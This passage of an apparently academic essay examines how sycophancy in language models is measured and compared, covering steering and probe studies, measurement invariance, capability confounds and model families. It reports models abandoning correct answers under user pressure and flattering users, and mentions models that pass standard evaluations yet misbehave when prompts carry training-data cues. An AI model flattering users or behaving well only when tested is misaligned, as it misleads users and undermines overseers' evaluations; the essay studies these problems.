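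Nobody has shown that language models contain a single quantity like u. One candidate is a persona, and the directions that Mahadik and Skapars built from flatterers and yes-men might help find it. A researcher could train one copy of a model on praise normally and another copy while preventing any change along those directions. If sycophantic agreement rose only in the first copy, that would be good evidence of a common cause that steering along the praise direction had not revealed. If it rose in both, something other than a change along those directions must have caused the rise.

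"Sycophancy" may therefore be projectible for the effects of some interventions but not others. An engineer who suppresses praise by steering has little reason to expect fewer wrong agreements. If she trains the praise away, she might get fewer, but how many depends on her examples and the model. Training can also teach a model to behave well only in settings that resemble the tests. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some attempts to remove emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard evaluations but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the original training data. The engineer should therefore test for wrong agreements in ordinary conversations and in conversations that resemble the data that taught the model to flatter.

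## Comparing the same behaviour across AI models

Steering changed factual and opinion sycophancy together in Gemma but partly separately in LLaMA, so what an engineer learns about sycophancy in one model may not hold for another. Rankings of models can go wrong for the same reason. If a company choosing between two chatbots reads that one has a sycophancy rate of 40% and the other 55%, it needs to know whether the test measures the same thing in both before it acts on those figures.

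### Scores, behaviours and mechanisms

Someone who calls two models equally sycophantic might mean that they got the same score, that they show the same behaviour, or that the same mechanism produces it in both.

Two models get the same score if their results match on one test with the same prompts, settings and grader. They show the same behaviour only if they also respond alike across the situations the category covers, and change in similar ways when the situation changes. They share a mechanism if similar parts and processes produce the behaviour, so that an intervention that works in one has a good chance of working in the other. A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee equal scores, just as two thermostats of the same make can hold rooms at different temperatures.

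Equal scores don't guarantee the same behaviour either. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that when a user challenged Gemma-3-4B's answers to factual questions, the model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one on 21% of the questions and kept a correct answer on 31%. It had therefore answered about 52% of the questions correctly at first, then abandoned 40% of those correct answers. A model that answered 84% correctly at first and abandoned a quarter of those answers would also score 21%, but it would keep 75% of its correct answers, compared with 60% for Gemma-3-4B.

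Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *ActTraitBench*. They scored 14 models on five personality traits, once from a questionnaire and once from decisions in short scenarios, and averaged the squared differences between the two sets of scores. This gap was 0.445 for people and 0.189 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The smaller gap is weak evidence of consistency, because the model's scores on both tests were close to the middle of the scale. A program that answered "3 out of 5" to everything would have a gap of zero despite having no personality.

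### Measurement invariance

A test has *measurement invariance* if equal amounts of a trait give equal expected scores in every group tested. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a stricter definition from the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | trait = y, group = g) = F(X | trait = y)

Here F is the whole distribution of scores, not just the average. The equation means that once we know how much of the trait someone has, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

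Psychologists test for invariance in steps, using the one-factor model. They check whether the loadings are equal across groups, then the intercepts, and sometimes the error variances. To compare average scores between groups, they need equal loadings and intercepts.

Suppose that a tendency to defer to users runs from 0 to 1, and that models A and B both have a level of 0.5. Their loadings on a sycophancy test are both 0.6, but A's intercept is 0.10 and B's is 0.25. On this scale, the intercept is the score expected from a model that never defers. Their expected scores are:

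A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40

B: 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55

The two models defer equally, but B looks more sycophantic. Applying A's intercept to B would put B's trait level at (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.6 = 0.75.

The intercepts could differ for a trivial reason. For example, B may often open with "That's a fair point" before repeating the correct answer, and the grader may count that phrase as agreement.

Unequal loadings cause a different problem, because the size of the error then depends on the trait level. If a model C has an intercept of 0.25 and a loading of 0.3, A and C both score 0.40 when their trait levels are 0.5. When both trait levels are 0.1, A scores 0.16 and C scores 0.28, so C looks worse even though the two models have the same trait level. When both are 0.9, A looks worse, with a score of 0.64 against 0.52 for C.

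### Anchor items and item-level comparison

Researchers can't detect B's higher intercept from its total score, because a trait level of 0.75 with A's intercept would also give 0.55. They have to look at individual items. They start with *anchor items*, which they have independent reason to think work the same way in both models, and use them to put the models on a common scale.

In the example, the test might have 20 items. Ten require the model to answer with a single letter, which leaves no room for a polite opening. The other ten allow a free reply.

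| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single-letter items (anchors) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten free-reply items | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| All 20 items | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The models match on the anchors, so the whole difference comes from the free replies. B's intercept is 0.10 on the anchors and 0.40 on the other items, which averages to 0.25. The researchers can now regrade B's free replies, counting only the final answer. If B's score on those items falls to 0.40, the polite phrase caused the difference.

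If it stays at 0.70, B really gives way more often when it can write freely. In that case, the researchers were wrong to assume a single trait and should report two scores. Item scores can show where models differ, but not whether the difference comes from a flaw in the test or a real feature of the models.

The method is also partly circular, because researchers must trust some items before they can check the rest. If B's habit inflated its score equally on all 20 items, no item would stand out and the method would miss the problem. Choosing anchors for a stated reason and repeating the analysis with different ones reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

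Loadings and intercepts are also hard to estimate for A and B, because psychologists estimate them from many people in each group, and A and B are single models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) note that researchers disagree about whether to treat a language model as an individual or a population. They created variation by asking models to answer as 100 different characters. Without the characters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answers to most questions every time, even with increased randomness. But variation between characters might reflect how a model plays roles more than any trait of its own.

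### Human personality tests

The same study tested whether personality questionnaires are invariant between people and three models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These questionnaires include reversed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". The models often agreed with both.

To measure this, the researchers put all the answers on one scale by subtracting each reversed answer from 6. They then subtracted each respondent's average on the reversed items from their average on the ordinary ones. The result should be about zero, as it was in a sample of just over a million people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which is very unusual for a person. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people's scores.

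This bias toward agreeing works like a shifted intercept, because it raises scores on ordinary items and lowers them on reversed ones whatever the trait level. If a test has equal numbers of each, the bias can cancel out in the total. A program that answers 5 to everything on such a test scores 5 on ordinary items and 1 on reversed ones, so its average is 3, close to the human average for most personality traits. A researcher who saw only the totals could conclude that the program had a typical human personality.

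The models' answers also did not separate into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. But Llama 2's answers had a reliability of 0.94, which would normally count as excellent. Reliability can be high simply because a model's answers are all skewed in the same direction.

### Self-report and behaviour in 25 models

One possible remedy is to write questionnaires for language models instead of borrowing human ones. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this with 300 items about chatbot behaviours such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras found five factors, including guardedness and verbosity, which were almost identical in the first 15 runs and the last 15.

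The factors predicted behaviour much less well. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings of its replies was 0.09. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

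Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain such a weak result. Human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings from a panel of language models. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations with self-report were still between −0.18 and 0.26. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40 before correction. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single factor is imprecise, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the average is only 0.18.

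Question format also mattered a great deal. Some questions asked models to rate a statement about themselves, and others asked them to choose what they would do in a scenario. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when they covered the same tendency. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots is more cautious should therefore watch how they respond to requests, because asking them how cautious they are reveals almost nothing.

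### Capability in disguise

A behavioural test can also measure a model's knowledge. Imagine a test with four-option questions in which the user always suggests a particular wrong answer, and suppose the suggestion doesn't affect either of two models. The weaker model can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, so it picks the user's answer in 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, of cases. The stronger model can answer 90% and picks the user's answer in 2.5% of cases. The weaker model appears four times as sycophantic only because it guesses more often.

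If 50 models differed only in knowledge, any two such tests would rank them in the same order. A researcher would find excellent convergent validity and might report that both tests measure sycophancy.

Researchers can guard against this by also asking every question without the user's suggestion. Without it, the weaker model would still choose that wrong answer 10% of the time, which would show that the suggestion had no effect. Researchers can also restrict a comparison to questions that both models answer correctly when asked neutrally. These questions will be easier than the original set, though, and the stronger model may still be surer of its answers.

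Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent check on such problems in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably, and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, generally agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. For several safety concepts, including bias and refusal, benchmarks for the same concept often agreed poorly.

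Some of the safety benchmarks seemed to track capability. In one question from BBQ, a well-known bias test, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

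Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would get individual benchmark items right. For each pair of benchmarks, they used either one ability score per model for both or a separate score for each. When the two benchmarks tested the same concept, separate scores improved the AUROC by an average of 0.012 for capability pairs and 0.032 for safety pairs. One underlying ability was therefore nearly enough to account for the capability results but somewhat less adequate for the safety results.

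Separate scores helped most when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. But models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, as would happen if both results depended on how cautious a model is. The version with one ability score can represent only abilities that help on both benchmarks, so unless the researchers reversed the scores on one of them, it would fit badly even if both results depended on the same trait.

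Desai and colleagues included only one test of sycophancy, so their study can't show whether different tests of it agree. They grouped that test with others under "unsafe behavior", and more capable models generally did worse on the group as a whole. But the group also includes a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which a capable model will do badly almost by definition, so the overall result is weak evidence about sycophancy.

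Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever concept they tested. When Desai and colleagues grouped formats into only two types, benchmarks with a language model as judge and all others, sharing a format predicted similar rankings but sharing a concept did not. Two sycophancy tests with the same judge could therefore rank models similarly because of how that judge scores answers.

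*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined how much of the agreement between tests comes from model size. The data covered 4,395 models and 19 tasks, such as tracking objects that people swap or detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that seemed to reflect mainly model size.

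These were tests of ability, but a researcher could use the same method on behavioural scores. The remaining 0.48 still partly reflects general capability, because two models of equal size can differ greatly in the quality of their training. Correcting for capability can also remove a real difference between models. If knowing more makes a larger model less willing to accept false claims, its users benefit from that. The correction is therefore more useful for studying what produces deference than for choosing a model.

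### One form of sycophancy or two

The comparisons so far have assumed that all models have the same traits and differ only in how much of each they have. The study by Baez and colleagues of factual and opinion sycophancy gives some reason to doubt this. As well as steering two models, they trained probes to tell sycophantic replies from others. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

| Model | Training examples | Tested on factual | Tested on opinion |
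|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on either form worked nearly as well on the other in Gemma, but poorly in Llama. Together with the steering results, this suggests that the two forms have largely the same representation in Gemma and more distinct ones in Llama.

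The last row complicates that reading because a probe trained on both forms scored 0.92 on each. A single direction in Llama's activations therefore separates sycophantic replies from others in both forms. As with Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe, that direction might be a general signal or a combination of narrower ones. Each model also wrote its own replies, so a probe could fail to transfer in Llama because the wording of its sycophantic replies differed more between facts and opinions than in other models. Baez and colleagues controlled for length and several other features but accept that subtle differences probably remain.

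They also found that, in Llama, steering the two forms separately reduced sycophancy more than steering them together. With one combined direction, the lowest rates were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With a separate direction for each form, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Part of this gain might come from having two settings to adjust instead of one.

If the difference between the models is real, factual and opinion sycophancy are roughly one behaviour in Gemma but two in Llama. An engineer who reduced factual sycophancy in Gemma could expect opinion sycophancy to fall too, but in Llama she would need to check. Averaging the two rates would lose little information about Gemma but a lot about Llama. Adjusting the intercepts could not make a single score mean the same thing in both models.

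Other researchers have found more similarity between models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* covers 12 models from five developers. In each, a small set of attention heads carried a signal that a statement was wrong, both when the model judged the statement alone and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed factual accuracy. The same heads were involved when the model agreed with an opinion, but their output was in a direction perpendicular to the one for factual statements.

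Factual and opinion sycophancy therefore share a mechanism if we describe it by which heads take part, but have different mechanisms if we describe it by what the heads write. Craver raised the same problem with mechanical and quartz watches. Which description is useful depends on the intervention, since silencing the heads could affect both forms of sycophancy, while steering along a single direction might affect only one form.

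Noël's *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* also reports a common mechanism, but in a different component, which processes each token separately, unlike an attention head. In 10 of 11 models, weakening the strongest pattern in the component's weights in a single layer reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, and strengthening it increased sycophancy. The two results could describe successive steps in one process, or mechanisms for different kinds of test. Even if both are right and most models have a similar mechanism, an engineer can't assume that hers does.

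### Why 4,500 models are not 4,500 observations

Nobody has a list of all possible AI models to sample from, and the existing models are related. A result that holds in ten of 11 models is therefore weaker evidence about models in general than it would be if the 11 were a random sample. In that case the evidence would be fairly strong, with a 95% confidence interval for the true proportion running from about 59% to nearly 100%.

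Developers make many models by further training an existing *base model*. They also use *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Most developers train on much of the same public text. Sühr and colleagues (2025) note that a popular leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which come from very few base models.

Statisticians have a simple formula for what such relationships cost. If n models fall into families of m, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, then for estimating an average,

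effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 4,500 models came from 30 base models, with 150 in each family, and scores within a family correlated at 0.5. The effective number of independent models would be 4,500 / 75.5, or about 60. The weakest correlation between two of Kearns's tasks was 0.11. With 4,395 independent models, its standard error would be about 0.015, so the correlation would clearly differ from zero. With 60, the standard error would be about 0.13, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

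Researchers can partly allow for this by treating each family as a unit. Desai and colleagues resampled whole families to calculate their confidence intervals. Contreras repeated the factor analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. Most factors barely changed, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61. Researchers usually want at least 0.95.

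Families from different developers aren't fully independent either. Wang and colleagues found that stating the user's opinion induced sycophancy across several model families, while claiming expertise made almost no difference in any of them. Nyoma's deception probe transferred between some families, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. In the anxiety experiment that Schulz and Scheuber reanalysed, models from other developers correctly predicted how the questionnaire scores would rise and fall.

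Contreras found a subtler sign of dependence. On a factor called responsiveness, roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. No language model rated models from its own developer, and the length and formatting of the replies didn't explain the result. The self-reports and the model ratings may both reflect a picture of a good assistant that differs somewhat from people's. But the difference between the correlations was barely statistically significant in a single test, and Contreras regards it as suggestive.

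Models could also resemble one another without a common origin. If every developer rewards replies that users like, each model may independently learn to flatter, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two models with the same rewards but on text with no overlap. If both became sycophantic to a similar degree, a common origin would not be needed to explain the resemblance.

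### From current models to future ones

Common ancestry makes the existing models a poor random sample, but it can also make categories more reliable for extrapolating from one model to another. If related models form one of Millikan's historical kinds, a quirk found in one is evidence about the others. If a tester finds that three models trained from the same base model all overpraise poems, they have some reason to expect the same of a fourth model from that base.

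How much an engineer can infer from one model about a related one depends on what was copied between them. A model made by further training a base model starts with the same weights, so it may inherit both the behaviour and the mechanism behind it. A model trained only on another's replies may pick up the behaviour without the mechanism, and perhaps only in situations like those in its training examples. The engineer would therefore have better grounds for expecting a fix developed for the original model to work on the first kind of model than on the second.

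When researchers recreated well-known test sets for image classifiers, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence that rankings are this stable only if the models were trained on the same data. A ranking may therefore carry over to a new test because the models had similar training, and may not hold for a model trained differently.

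Even models from the same family can behave differently. In ActTraitBench, the gap between self-report and decisions was 0.234 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 0.849 for the 32-billion-parameter one and 1.541 for the largest. A tester who extrapolated from the smallest of these three to the largest would have underestimated the gap by a factor of more than six. The cause is unclear because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the models differ in training and reasoning settings as well as size.

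There is little evidence about later generations of models. Desai and colleagues split their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and their main findings held in both groups. This gives some support to claims about which benchmarks agree with each other, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular behaviour will persist. The result is also limited to models trained to follow instructions.

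Findings about sycophancy in current models are a reasonable first guess about future models if developers keep using the same kinds of text and rewards. If developers stop rewarding models for pleasing users, that guess loses much of its support, however many current models show the same behaviour. Testing another hundred relatives of Llama wouldn't restore that support, just as testing more jade from the same mine wouldn't reveal the second mineral called jade.

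### What to report

A researcher who compares models can avoid most of these problems by reporting what each model did, in which situations and how often, rather than claiming that B is more sycophantic than A. She should also give the exact version of each model, since a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model more sycophantic.

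An invented example shows the advantage of reporting a profile instead of one number. A researcher comparing two models takes a random sample of English questions from a company's help desk and keeps 400 that both models answer correctly when asked neutrally. She then has a user object once to each answer. She also tests how often the models overpraise weak essays and how often they side with both parties to a quarrel.

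| Form of behaviour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after one objection | 12% | 20% |
| Overpraises a weak essay | 35% | 15% |
| Sides with both parties to a quarrel | 30% | 31% |
| Average | 26% | 22% |

A looks more sycophantic on average, and a writing school might prefer B. But the company wants a chatbot that stands by correct answers, and A does that better. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models' rates on this measure run from about 9% to 15% and from 16% to 24%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions.

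The researcher should also report how she graded the replies and each model's results on individual items, so that others can look for differences like B's polite opening. The intervals cover only the pool she sampled, so to make a claim about French, or about five objections, she needs a further test or a reason to think the change doesn't matter. To claim that B's lower rate of overpraise comes from a weaker version of A's mechanism, she would have to intervene in both models. She should rerun the tests when either developer releases an update.
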